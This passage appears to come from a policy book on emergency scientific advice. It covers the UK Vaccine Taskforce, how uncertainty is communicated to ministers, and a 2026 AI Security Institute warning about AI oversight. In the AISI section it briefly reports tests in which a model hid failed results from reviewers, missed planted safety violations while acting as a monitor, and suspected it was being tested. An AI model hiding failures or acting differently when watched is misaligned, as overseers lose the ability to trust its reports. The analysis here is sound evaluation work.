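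Buying this early required quick decisions. In July, as the taskforce was about to sign an outline deal with Pfizer and BioNTech, the companies warned that the US government planned to requisition their entire supply. To secure its place, the UK had to agree within 24 hours to cover the companies' legal liabilities. It managed this because officials had spent the previous weeks estimating what those liabilities might cost. This is Bingham's account, and she has an interest in presenting events favourably, but the preparation she describes would be useful in any emergency purchase.

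### Trials and factories

The UK at first planned to vaccinate about 30 million people, so it was a small customer compared with the United States or the European Union. The taskforce tried to make the UK more attractive to vaccine companies by helping them with trials and production. It funded an NHS register of people willing to take part in vaccine trials, which had more than 540,000 volunteers by August 2022. Novavax recruited 15,000 people for a trial in the UK.

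The government had committed £302 million to manufacturing by December 2020. A national vaccine factory, the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, was still unfinished, so the taskforce put new equipment into an existing Oxford Biomedica plant. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) reports that the plant made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. Before anyone knew which vaccines would work, the taskforce also reserved a factory in Wales to put them into vials.

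The UK gave its first Pfizer-BioNTech vaccination outside a trial on 8 December, six days before the United States began. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praises the taskforce's work and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail, but also credits Britain's research base and the medicines regulator, which reviewed trial data as they arrived.

### Why the taskforce bought seven vaccines

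In April 2020, vaccine experts told Bingham that a candidate already in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of working. If seven candidates each have that chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁷, or about 68%. With 12 candidates, the number the taskforce first planned to buy, it would be about 86%.

The chance that at least one vaccine succeeds depends heavily on the estimated chance of success for each. The taskforce's business case put that estimate at 5% to 10%, which would give seven independent candidates only a 30% to 52% chance of at least one success.

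It also depends on the failures being independent, and these were not. Six of the seven vaccines were designed to make the immune system recognise the virus's spike protein. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the spike was the right target, and that each vaccine aimed at it had a 30% chance of working if it was and no chance if it wasn't. Each vaccine would still have a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among seven such vaccines would be 46%, compared with 68% if their failures were independent.

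On these figures, six spike vaccines have a 44% chance of at least one success, and adding a seventh raises it by less than two percentage points. Instead adding a vaccine with an independent 15% chance of success raises it to about 52%. This was a good reason to include Valneva's whole-virus vaccine, although its chance of success was only partly independent because the whole virus includes the spike.

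All seven vaccines eventually won approval. If each had had an independent 15% chance, the odds against that would have been nearly 600,000 to one. The experts were probably too pessimistic, and the successes were probably linked, because the spike turned out to be a good target for all of them. Buying only one vaccine would still have been risky, because Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's largest vaccine companies, had to redesign their vaccine and won approval two years after Pfizer and BioNTech.

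### Conflicts of interest and criticism

The government held no open competition for Bingham's unpaid post. She had been at university with Johnson, and her husband was a Treasury minister. Critics accused her of cronyism. An open competition might have taken weeks that the government did not have, but ministers could have published their reasons for choosing her. Her six-month term at least limited the harm a bad choice could have done.

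Officials examined Bingham's business interests before confirming her appointment. She left two boards, and her firm, SV Health Investors, agreed that its funds would not invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was in the post. An investment trust the firm managed also stopped trading vaccine shares until a year after she left the post. Bingham says that everyone in the taskforce had the same kind of review and that nobody was involved with a COVID-19 vaccine company.

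These rules made it harder for her to profit from the contracts, but they left her business relationships in place. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, which owned Janssen, had both invested in a dementia fund that her firm managed. Pfizer had also bought a company that Dix had run, and Dix led the scientific checks on Pfizer's vaccine. These contacts helped the taskforce reach senior people in the companies quickly, so a government that hires specialists for their contacts has to accept some risk of conflicts of interest. It can reduce the risk by publishing the connections and asking someone with no ties to a company to review the checks on its product.

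Critics also objected to the taskforce's use of a public relations firm, Admiral Associates. Bingham replies that BEIS's press office lacked the skills to recruit volunteers for trials, that civil servants handled the contract, and that she had no previous relationship with the firm.

The National Audit Office found more serious weaknesses in how the taskforce was organised. The government did not settle the detailed responsibilities of the official in charge of the taskforce's performance until November 2020. Public Health England and the NHS, which had to deliver the vaccines, had no regular senior representatives on the taskforce's programme board until September. Bingham complained that the audit had distracted her staff at a crucial time. But a check in the first month on who was responsible for what would have taken little time and might have brought the NHS in sooner.

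Some of the praise for the taskforce should be treated with similar care. In June 2020 Bingham asked Sir Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, to review its work so that she could answer critics within government. His review was enthusiastic. *Report finds UK Vaccine Taskforce worked "decisively" in fight against COVID-19* (Rees, 2020) covers his second review, in December, which was also favourable. Sykes became the taskforce's chair the next year. A November 2020 review by the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government body that assesses large projects, is stronger evidence. It attributed the taskforce's success to "expertise and agility".

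### What happened to the capability

Bingham left in December 2020 and Dix took over. Bingham says he never received a letter of appointment or the same cooperation from officials, and resigned as a result. In her view, civil servants then removed the industry experts and went back to treating companies as adversaries. The taskforce closed in September 2022. Its work on vaccine supply became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency, and its manufacturing programme moved to the Office for Life Sciences.

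In 2022, the manufacturing centre's board sold the unfinished site to Catalent, an American company, which paused work on it later that year. The UK government's review is more positive about manufacturing as a whole, saying that the UK had enough capacity without the centre and citing a new partnership with Moderna and more than £500 million of private investment. But the capacity that sufficed for COVID-19 vaccines may not be enough for the next disease, and Bingham herself says that the taskforce fell short of its aim of preparing the UK for one.

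Newswav's *Covid inquiry* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended a pharmaceutical expert advisory panel. Such a panel could keep some industry knowledge available to the government. It would not replace the taskforce's negotiators or its budget, so the government would still need a plan to put both in place quickly.

### Using a taskforce for AI

Several of the taskforce's features would suit AI work, and the UK modelled its 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce on it. The most useful feature is a goal specific enough for a taskforce to know what to buy, whom to hire and when it has finished, such as "give every electricity company a tool for finding the flaws that AI models exploit, by June" rather than "make AI safe". A small panel of ministers with an agreed budget could then approve purchases within days.

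Bingham could afford to work unpaid for seven months, but few AI engineers could do so for several years. The government would have to offer salaries that at least partly compete with those of AI companies. It should also decide at the start which posts will become permanent, so that the government keeps the expertise after the emergency ends.

The comparison is weaker when the government may need to restrain a company. Vaccine makers and the taskforce both wanted the vaccines to work, and a company hoping for an order had a reason to answer questions. When Moderna was reluctant to give details of its manufacturing plans, the taskforce placed only a small order and relied on other suppliers. An adviser deciding whether to recommend delaying an AI model's release cannot go to another supplier for the facts about that model, and the developer may lose money by being candid.

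The portfolio calculation also works against the government here, because a single dangerous model might be enough to cause a disaster, just as a single successful vaccine could be enough. If seven developers each had an independent 15% chance of releasing such a model, the chance of at least one release would be the same 68%, and adding developers would raise it.

The medicines regulator, rather than the Vaccine Taskforce, decided whether the vaccines were safe enough to use. It dealt with the companies separately and could refuse approval. A government that sets up an AI taskforce to work closely with developers should likewise give the job of recommending restrictions to a different body, whose staff can meet their targets without the developers' goodwill.

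## Stating uncertainty so that ministers can use it

Experts told Kate Bingham that each vaccine had a 15% chance of success. That figure was probably too low, but she could plan with it, and anyone who disagreed could propose a different one. Ministers more often hear that something is "possible", "likely" or "highly uncertain", and they can't judge from those words how worried to be.

### Four meanings of "uncertain"

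Part of the trouble is that advisers use one word for four different things.

A minister who hears that a river has a 30% chance of flooding a town this winter can decide whether a barrier is worth its cost. If the forecasters know the river well, the minister has no reason to wait for more research.

Confidence is a judgement about the evidence behind a probability. In the invented test of an AI model, the model took over a simulated electricity network in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 54%. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would shrink to about 27% to 33%. A minister who has only the smaller test might sensibly pay for another week of testing. (More attempts would not show whether the simulation resembles a real network, so confidence could still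 be low.)

An average can hide disagreement among experts. If four experts each put the chance of an attack at 50%, the average is 50%. It is also 50% if two say 10% and two say 90%, but then at least two of them are badly wrong, and the minister should find out what they disagree about.

A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, and may have no probability assigned to it. SAGE's worst case of February 2020, in which 80% of the population caught the virus, was a scenario of this kind.

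### Two scales for probability and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, had meant a chance of about 65%. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Organisations have since tried to give such words fixed meanings. UK intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a senior Cabinet Office official. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own scale.

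| UK yardstick | Probability | IPCC likelihood scale | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
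| Remote chance | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The yardstick used by UK intelligence analysts has gaps between its ranges, which discourage analysts from claiming more precision than they have. "Unlikely" on this yardstick means a chance of about one in three. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 2% probability counts as both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A panel with members from both intelligence and climate science therefore has to choose one scale and say which one it is using.

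Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. UK analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. IPCC authors consider how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". An earlier version of the IPCC scale attached odds to these levels, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. This made confidence easy to mistake for likelihood, and the IPCC dropped the odds in 2010.

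The IPCC's approach combines disagreement and weak evidence in one rating. This is a drawback for ministers because more research may fix weak evidence, while resolving disagreement may require a second team or a better question.

The lowest term on the UK yardstick, "remote chance", can mean one in a million or one in 20, and a one in 20 chance of a national disaster is alarming. Southwood called the risk from BSE "remote", and ministers treated it as negligible. When the harm would be very large, advisers should give the number as well as the phrase.

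### What the experiments found

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. One experiment ran inside a real news report on the BBC News website.

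People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal warnings caused most of the fall, and numerical ranges caused little. This is good evidence for using ranges, although the participants were reading about fairly calm subjects and had no decision to make. The experiments also measured trust straight away, so they could not show what happens when a confident claim later proves false, as ministers' claims about beef did. The results may therefore understate the benefits of candour.

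Readers can also misinterpret probability words. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people to read 13 sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability each one conveyed. Their estimates were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and varied widely. Readers' political views and beliefs about climate change partly explained the variation. Giving people the IPCC's table of definitions did not solve the problem.

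Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages in a study published in 2014. Almost everywhere, readers again took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", although many still got it wrong.

The drift makes rare dangers seem common and near-certain ones seem doubtful. A minister who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will think there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the authors meant 10% at most. Ministers may be better readers than the volunteers were, but printing the range each time takes little effort.

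### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, the day Boris Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published the paper now known as Report 9, on how to slow COVID-19. Its most famous figure was a projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a scenario Report 9 called "unlikely".

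That figure came from a scenario which assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. Other reproduction numbers gave totals ranging from 410,000 deaths at 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6. The scenario left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of beds.

Another result mattered more to ministers. Ferguson and colleagues modelled a three-month package close to the one SAGE had been recommending, in which people with symptoms and their households stayed at home and people over 70 reduced their contacts. They assumed that 70% of people with symptoms and half of households would comply. In the model, the package halved deaths but still left about 250,000, and at the peak patients would have needed at least eight times as many intensive care beds as the country had. The researchers concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the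 only viable strategy, but said they had not considered the ethical or economic consequences.

The conclusion about beds did not depend on the model being precise. Even if its estimate of demand had been four times the true figure, patients would still have needed twice the available beds under the package. Ministers could have used a sentence saying this, because it shows how wrong the estimate would have to be before the decision changed.

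Such a margin was necessary because the model was sensitive to its inputs. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Wouter Edeling and colleagues, 2021) found that 19 of the model's 940 inputs had the largest effects, and that the model could magnify uncertainty in them by up to 300%. Report 9 showed what happened when a few inputs changed, but did not give a range that combined all the main uncertainties.

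Public debate mostly ignored that the figure of 510,000 deaths assumed the country did nothing. On 25 March, two days after the lockdown began, Ferguson told MPs that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retraction, but he was estimating deaths under a different policy. Others later cited the lower death toll as proof that Report 9 was wrong. Nobody can test the 510,000 figure directly, because the country did act. The 20,000 figure was a forecast of what would actually happen, and it was much too low. The UK had passed 40,000 deaths by the end of June.

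### The chart of 31 October 2020

Johnson announced a second lockdown for England at a press conference on 31 October 2020. Patrick Vallance showed a chart of four modelling groups' projections of how many people might die each day that winter without new measures. The highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day, and the others peaked much lower. Newspapers led with the 4,000 figure.

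The modellers had drawn the curves in early October while working on a new reasonable worst-case scenario. They assumed no change in policy or behaviour, so the curves did not reflect the regional restrictions that began in the middle of the month. The chart labelled the curves as scenarios, but television viewers had only a few seconds to read the label.

The highest curve showed about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the true number was between 200 and 300. Anyone who compared the curve with the deaths so far could have seen that it was far too high, and the modellers themselves had newer, lower results.

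Vallance told MPs three days later that he regretted it if people had not understood that the 4,000 figure came from an older scenario. He thought the six-week projections, shown on another chart at the same press conference, were a better guide. But that chart contained an error, and within a week officials had lowered its upper limit for early December from about 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation asked the government to publish the data and assumptions behind such figures when ministers first use them.

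The mistakes did not show that the lockdown was unnecessary. Even with further restrictions, deaths reached more than 1,000 a day in January, partly because a more infectious variant was spreading. But the chart was easy for opponents of the lockdown to attack, and the corrected six-week projection would have been enough to support the case for urgent action.

Ministers who wait for overwhelming evidence before they act may encourage advisers to show the most alarming chart. Sasse and colleagues found that the prime minister and other ministers sometimes waited in this way, and an adviser who expects that has a reason to make the evidence look overwhelming. Sasse and colleagues also thought scientists found it harder to explain their evidence when they always appeared beside ministers, and recommended more briefings led by scientists. At such a briefing, Vallance could have spent several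 minutes explaining what the curves assumed.

### AISI's warning to the prime minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) raised similar problems, but without a chart. In its central sentence, the institute's directors warned that AI capabilities could outpace human oversight and control. They were "highly uncertain" about this, limited the warning to "the current course" and mentioned "potentially significant consequences for harm".

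They gave two kinds of evidence for the warning, described in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). One was how much AI companies already rely on AI to build new models. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

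These figures support the view that automation is growing quickly, but both come from the companies themselves and nobody has independently audited them. OpenAI's figure measures the value of usage, and a company can use a lot of AI without making much progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that the ratings came from its own models.

Outside evidence is limited. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic with extensive access to the company. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied that Anthropic had redacted too much of the data, or that its spending on computing power might explain the gain. These sceptics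 work for Anthropic's competitors, but anyone can check whether a published report contains the data needed to support its conclusions.

The other evidence concerned oversight. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always acts as its developers intend. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. That is a poor result for using AI to supervise AI, although it concerns only one model. The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so it may behave differently in ordinary use, which is a better reason to doubt reassuring test results than worrying ones.

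The Straits Times quotes another part of the letter, in which the directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI drew a more cautious conclusion from a lack of evidence than ministers did over BSE, but the phrase has the same weakness as their "no evidence", because readers cannot tell whether experts have tested the techniques on more capable systems and seen them fail, or have not yet been able to test them.

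The central sentence leaves other things open. "Could" fits a probability of 2% or 80%. "Highly uncertain" may refer to the event, the evidence or a dispute among experts. The sentence gives no date and doesn't define what would count as leaving the current course. "Significant consequences" might mean more online fraud or many thousands of deaths.

### What Burnham and the press did with it

Burnham read the sentence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee with "highly uncertain" included. The 10 Downing Street press release left those words out. It used tentative phrases such as "it looks like we could be approaching", but its strongest line was that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

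News reports altered the warning a little further. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* weakened "highly uncertain" to "not certain", and quoted Burnham as saying "we're at the tipping point". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* applied the uncertainty to the pace of progress, whereas AISI had applied it to the whole judgement. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, paraphrased the prime minister as saying that AI could "soon" reach the point of improving itself, a time frame absent from AISI's central sentence. None of these changes is serious by itself, and readers could check them because the government had published the letter. But people are more likely to notice that they have changed 40% to 90% than that they have dropped an adverb.

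The vagueness probably did little harm on 30 November, because Burnham's first steps were cheap. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a fraction r of a harm M. It is worth taking if the probability of the harm is greater than C/(rM). For a harm of £100 billion that a measure would halve, the threshold is 0.2% if the measure costs £100 million. At that price, almost any reading of "could" would justify it. If the measure costs £20 billion, the threshold is 40%, and the minister needs to know much more about what AISI meant. (These sums are invented, and money is a crude measure of harm.)

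Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that governments needed to act whether the danger was the end of humanity or "marketing hype", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That argument justifies a cabinet committee or a set of testing standards, but not a long compulsory halt to AI development, which would be a bad policy if the danger were hype.

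### Rewriting AISI's claim

A more useful version would separate the parts that AISI's sentence combines. **All the figures, dates and survey results in this table are illustrative, and none is AISI's estimate.**

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | If companies keep automating AI research at the present rate and nobody adds new safeguards, |
| Likelihood | there is a realistic possibility (40% to 50%) |
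| Event and time frame | that by the end of 2028 AI will lead most of the research at one or more companies whose monitoring misses over a quarter of the serious safety violations that testers plant. |
| Consequences | If this happens, it is highly unlikely (10% to 20%) that a loss of control will kill more than 1,000 people or do more than £10 billion of damage within a year. |
| Confidence | Low. Most of the evidence on automation comes from the companies, and we have tested monitoring on only a few models. |
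| Disagreement | We asked 12 specialists how likely the event was. Eight said between 30% and 60%, two said less than 10% and two said more than 80%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can have original research ideas. |
| What would change our judgement | We would move to "likely" (55% to 75%) if outside auditors found that AI already led half of one company's research. We would move to "unlikely" (25% to 35%) if two independent teams caught 99% of planted violations in a more capable model. |

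Without the row on consequences, a minister might think there was a 40% to 50% chance of disaster. The chance that the event happens and causes severe harm is between 4% (0.4 × 0.1) and 10% (0.5 × 0.2), which is still high enough to justify a great deal of preparation.

Ministers need forecasts to include a date, because without one they cannot tell whether they have months or decades to prepare. Some experts would object. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, told the Harvard Gazette for *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI strikes him as "deluded or selling something". But a forecast of 40% to 50% by a certain date isn't a firm timetable, since it leaves at least an even chance that the event won't happen by then.

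A stronger objection is that the numbers would be little more than guesses. Under IPCC guidance, authors give a likelihood only when they have enough evidence for one, and otherwise describe the evidence and their confidence in it. That rule suits an assessment that takes years, but a minister who must decide this month will act on some probability anyway. It is better for that number to come from AISI, marked "low confidence", than from the minister's guess at what "could" means. If AISI's experts cannot agree even on a wide range, they should say so and offer two or three scenarios instead.

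Individual experts already attach numbers to such claims. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Because he gives a condition as well as a probability, a minister can ask him how far each precaution would reduce the risk. His estimate is one person's judgement, so AISI would need to compare it with others.

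Numbers would also let ministers check AISI's forecasts. The institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it. GPT-6.2 Astra then passed in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AISI's judgement in general, but it matters how sure the institute was. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AISI had given its prediction a 90% chance of coming true, it would have scored 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60%. If AISI made a few dozen forecasts a year with stated probabilities and published the scores, ministers could see how often the events it calls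 "likely" happen.

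## Getting advice heard and acted on

Even when good advice is available, ministers can reject it or never ask for it. In September 2020 SAGE told ministers plainly what it expected to happen without new restrictions, and they rejected its main proposal. A few weeks earlier, the Treasury had subsidised restaurant meals without consulting SAGE.

### "Following the science"

Early in the pandemic, British ministers claimed to be doing what scientists advised. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of Hallett's (2025) report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

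The phrase may have helped to persuade people to stay at home, but it was inaccurate, because ministers were also considering jobs, policing and what the public would accept. Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty stood beside them at the press conferences, and nobody was there to present the economic evidence, so the scientists seemed responsible for the decisions. Some SAGE members told Sasse and colleagues that they felt ministers were setting them up as scapegoats. Boris Johnson told the Inquiry that he saw the limits of the phrase after talking to Whitty on 28 February, more than two weeks before the first of those 30 press conferences.

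Claiming to "follow the science" also made disagreement hard to explain, because a government that says this and then rejects advice seems to have broken a promise. That autumn, journalists asked Johnson whether his scientists thought regional restrictions were working. He said the advice he had received suggested they were, but SAGE's published papers soon contradicted him.

Hallett prefers "informed by the science", but admits that even this leaves out everything else ministers consider. Ministers could name these other considerations so that voters can judge their reasons. For example, a minister could say, "SAGE advised us to close restaurants. We are keeping them open because we think the job losses would do more harm."

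### Eat Out to Help Out

On 8 July 2020 the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced that the government would pay half the price of restaurant meals, up to £10 a person, from Monday to Wednesday in August. The scheme, Eat Out to Help Out, subsidised about 160 million meals and cost about £840 million. According to openDemocracy, witnesses told the Inquiry that nobody had consulted Vallance, Whitty or SAGE before the launch. The BBC reported that Whitty called the scheme "eat out to help out the virus", and that Vallance thought it highly likely to have increased deaths.

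Sunak replied that the scheme had prevented devastating job losses and had not caused the second wave. He also told the Inquiry that the scientists had almost a month between the announcement and the launch in which to object. They could have done so, but they would have been asking a chancellor to abandon a policy he had already announced to Parliament, which is much harder than getting a draft changed.

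Thiemo Fetzer, an economist at the University of Warwick, estimated that the scheme accounted for 8% to 17% of new infection clusters while it ran. Infections also rose that autumn in countries without such a scheme, so Sunak is probably right that it did not cause the second wave by itself. But SAGE might have suggested a safer version, such as a discount that favoured outdoor tables or covered takeaways, which the scheme excluded. Either change would have helped restaurants with less indoor mixing.

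The same government had combined the two kinds of advice in June. SAGE wanted to keep the rule that people stay two metres apart. Vallance and Whitty then reviewed the rule with Simon Case, a senior Downing Street official, and Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser. They considered the severe cost to businesses and concluded that one metre was enough with precautions such as face masks. Sasse and colleagues' interviewees regarded this review as an exception.

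### The short lockdown that ministers rejected

By mid-September, infections were rising quickly. On 20 September, Johnson met scientists who disagreed about new restrictions, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford, a critic of lockdowns, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, told the Inquiry that scientists proposed a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", and that she did not remember Johnson saying anything in response. Her evidence appears in a press report, *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

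The next day SAGE put a circuit breaker on its shortlist of measures. It warned that without urgent action the country faced "a very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences", according to minutes quoted in The Week's *Revealed*. Johnson adopted only one of SAGE's measures, the advice to work from home, and on 22 September he added a 10pm closing time for pubs. He announced three tiers of regional restrictions on 12 October, and a four-week national lockdown began on 5 November.

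Hallett found that a lockdown in September could have made November's shorter and less severe. In a statement reported by the BBC, she said the November lockdown "might conceivably have been avoided altogether". That is uncertain, because SAGE thought that two strict weeks would set the epidemic back by about 28 days, which would only have postponed the problem unless something else changed in the meantime. Wales tried a 17-day lockdown from 23 October. Infections fell, then rose again, and Wales was back in lockdown before Christmas.

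Ministers could therefore reasonably ask what the country would do with the extra 28 days. They could have used the time to improve contact tracing, and each month's delay also brought vaccines closer. SAGE's proposal would have been harder to refuse if it had come with a plan for that time, but only ministers and their departments could have written one.

Johnson was right to listen to dissenters, but a single meeting with rival experts makes it easy for a prime minister to choose the opinion he likes. Officials could have asked each scientist to predict hospital admissions two weeks ahead, and reconvened the meeting when the figures came in.

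### PCAST from 2009 to 2020

The record of PCAST, the US president's council of outside advisers, includes one success, one refusal and one emergency in which it hardly took part.

In 2009 President Obama asked PCAST, his science advisory council, to review preparations for H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. PCAST published its report on 24 August, six weeks before the first Americans were vaccinated, and proposed specific steps that the administration could take at once. It recommended that one White House official, preferably the homeland security adviser, coordinate the main decisions, and that manufacturers put some vaccine into vials early so that high-risk people could have it by mid-September. The administration was already doing much of what PCAST proposed, so the report's influence is hard to measure. Production problems delayed the vaccine past mid-September.

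Advice can be influential even when its most quoted figure turns out to be far too high. PCAST described a plausible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that about 12,500 Americans had died.

The 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, was less well received. Obama had asked what else scientists could do to make forensic evidence reliable. For several methods of matching evidence to a suspect, PCAST checked whether researchers had measured how often examiners made mistakes. It found that analysis of DNA from one person was valid. Fingerprint analysis was valid too, but one study suggested that false matches could be as common as 1 in 18. Bite-mark analysis was not valid, and only one properly designed study had tested firearms analysis. PCAST wanted the attorney general to tell federal prosecutors not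 to use methods that failed its tests.

The attorney general, Loretta Lynch, declined within a day or so. The Justice Department said existing legal standards were sound, and the FBI disputed much of the science. The president had asked for the advice, but the people who would have to act on it had not, and it threatened their current cases and past convictions. The report also came out four months before Obama left office, so he had little time to press them.

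The report had more influence on judges than on the Justice Department, which had rejected it. Defence lawyers could still use it because it was public. In 2023 Maryland's highest court drew on it in ruling that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

President Trump did not re-establish PCAST until October 2019, almost three years into his term. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the council had no prepared role, and the White House relied on a separate coronavirus task force. PCAST's main report of 2020, published in June, was about AI, quantum computing and other "industries of the future". Some members of Obama's council published their own pandemic advice that spring, but this time the president had not asked for it.

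### Five conditions for influence

These cases suggest that advice has more influence when the adviser has access to the decision-maker, the advice arrives in time, the decision-maker wants the question answered, the advice includes options and their drawbacks, and the minister can question it.

| Case | Access | Timing | Did the decision-maker want an answer? | Options with costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
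| H1N1 report, 2009 | President asked for it | Before the vaccine was ready | Yes | Practical steps, mostly cheap | Government did much of it |
| Forensic science, 2016 | President, but not the Justice Department | Last months of the administration | President did; department did not | Did not settle the cost to prosecutors | Department refused; some judges used it |
| PCAST in the pandemic, 2020 | On paper | Council had only just restarted | No sign of it | None | Small part |
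| Two-metre rule, June 2020 | Advisers sat on the review | Before the decision | Yes | Yes | Followed |
| Eat Out to Help Out, 2020 | Available, but unused | Never asked | No | None | Scheme went ahead |
| Short lockdown, September 2020 | Prime minister heard it in person | Early enough to matter | Wanted to avoid a lockdown | Health effects only | Refused |

Six cases cannot prove that these conditions matter, but they show that access to leaders is not enough to get advice acted on. SAGE's scientists made their case to the prime minister in person and did not persuade him.

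Whether ministers want an answer seems to matter most, which is worrying because they are least likely to ask when they expect to dislike the answer. Advisers therefore need the right to raise subjects themselves. Scotland's COVID-19 advisory group had this right and, according to Hallett, used it eight times, on subjects from testing to how to explain risk.

The minister's ability to question advice is harder to judge. Vallance wrote in his diary on 22 July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Two months later Johnson had to decide whether to wait while infections doubled. Hallett recommends a short course for ministers and officials at the start of an emergency. An adviser can also ask the minister's office to write down its understanding of the advice, then correct any mistakes the same day. But people who understand advice may still disagree with it.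 The Justice Department's lawyers, for example, could follow PCAST's argument but had reasons to reject it.

Cost also affects whether governments act on advice. The prime minister could act on AISI's letter in November 2026 at little initial cost, whereas a lockdown is expensive from its first day. Ministers did accept the lockdown of March 2020, but only after models showed that hospitals would soon run out of intensive care beds. When a danger grows fast, a government that needs to see the harm coming before it pays for prevention will usually act too late.

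### How close ministers should be to the advice

Freedman is more concerned about welcome advice, which nobody has a reason to challenge, than about the usual worry that ministers will ignore unwelcome advice. In 2002 the British government asked its Joint Intelligence Committee how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons in a war, and later how to present the evidence to the public. Both questions assumed that Iraq had the weapons. Ministers never asked how strong the evidence was, or what UN inspectors should expect to find if it was right.

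Freedman sees a similar problem in March 2020. SAGE favoured introducing measures gradually, partly because it thought people might not put up with strict ones for long. This suited ministers who were reluctant to damage the economy. But politicians are expected to understand what the public will accept, and in the second week of March they could see that the public mood was changing. Scientists also assumed that somebody was protecting care homes, and closer questioning might have revealed that nobody had checked. Freedman therefore wants ministers to engage with advisers while the advice is still taking shape.

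Advisers have a reason to keep their distance from ministers, who may influence their findings. An adviser who knows what the prime minister hopes to hear may soften a conclusion without noticing. The public may also stop trusting advice that politicians helped to produce, which is why there was such a row when it emerged that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings.

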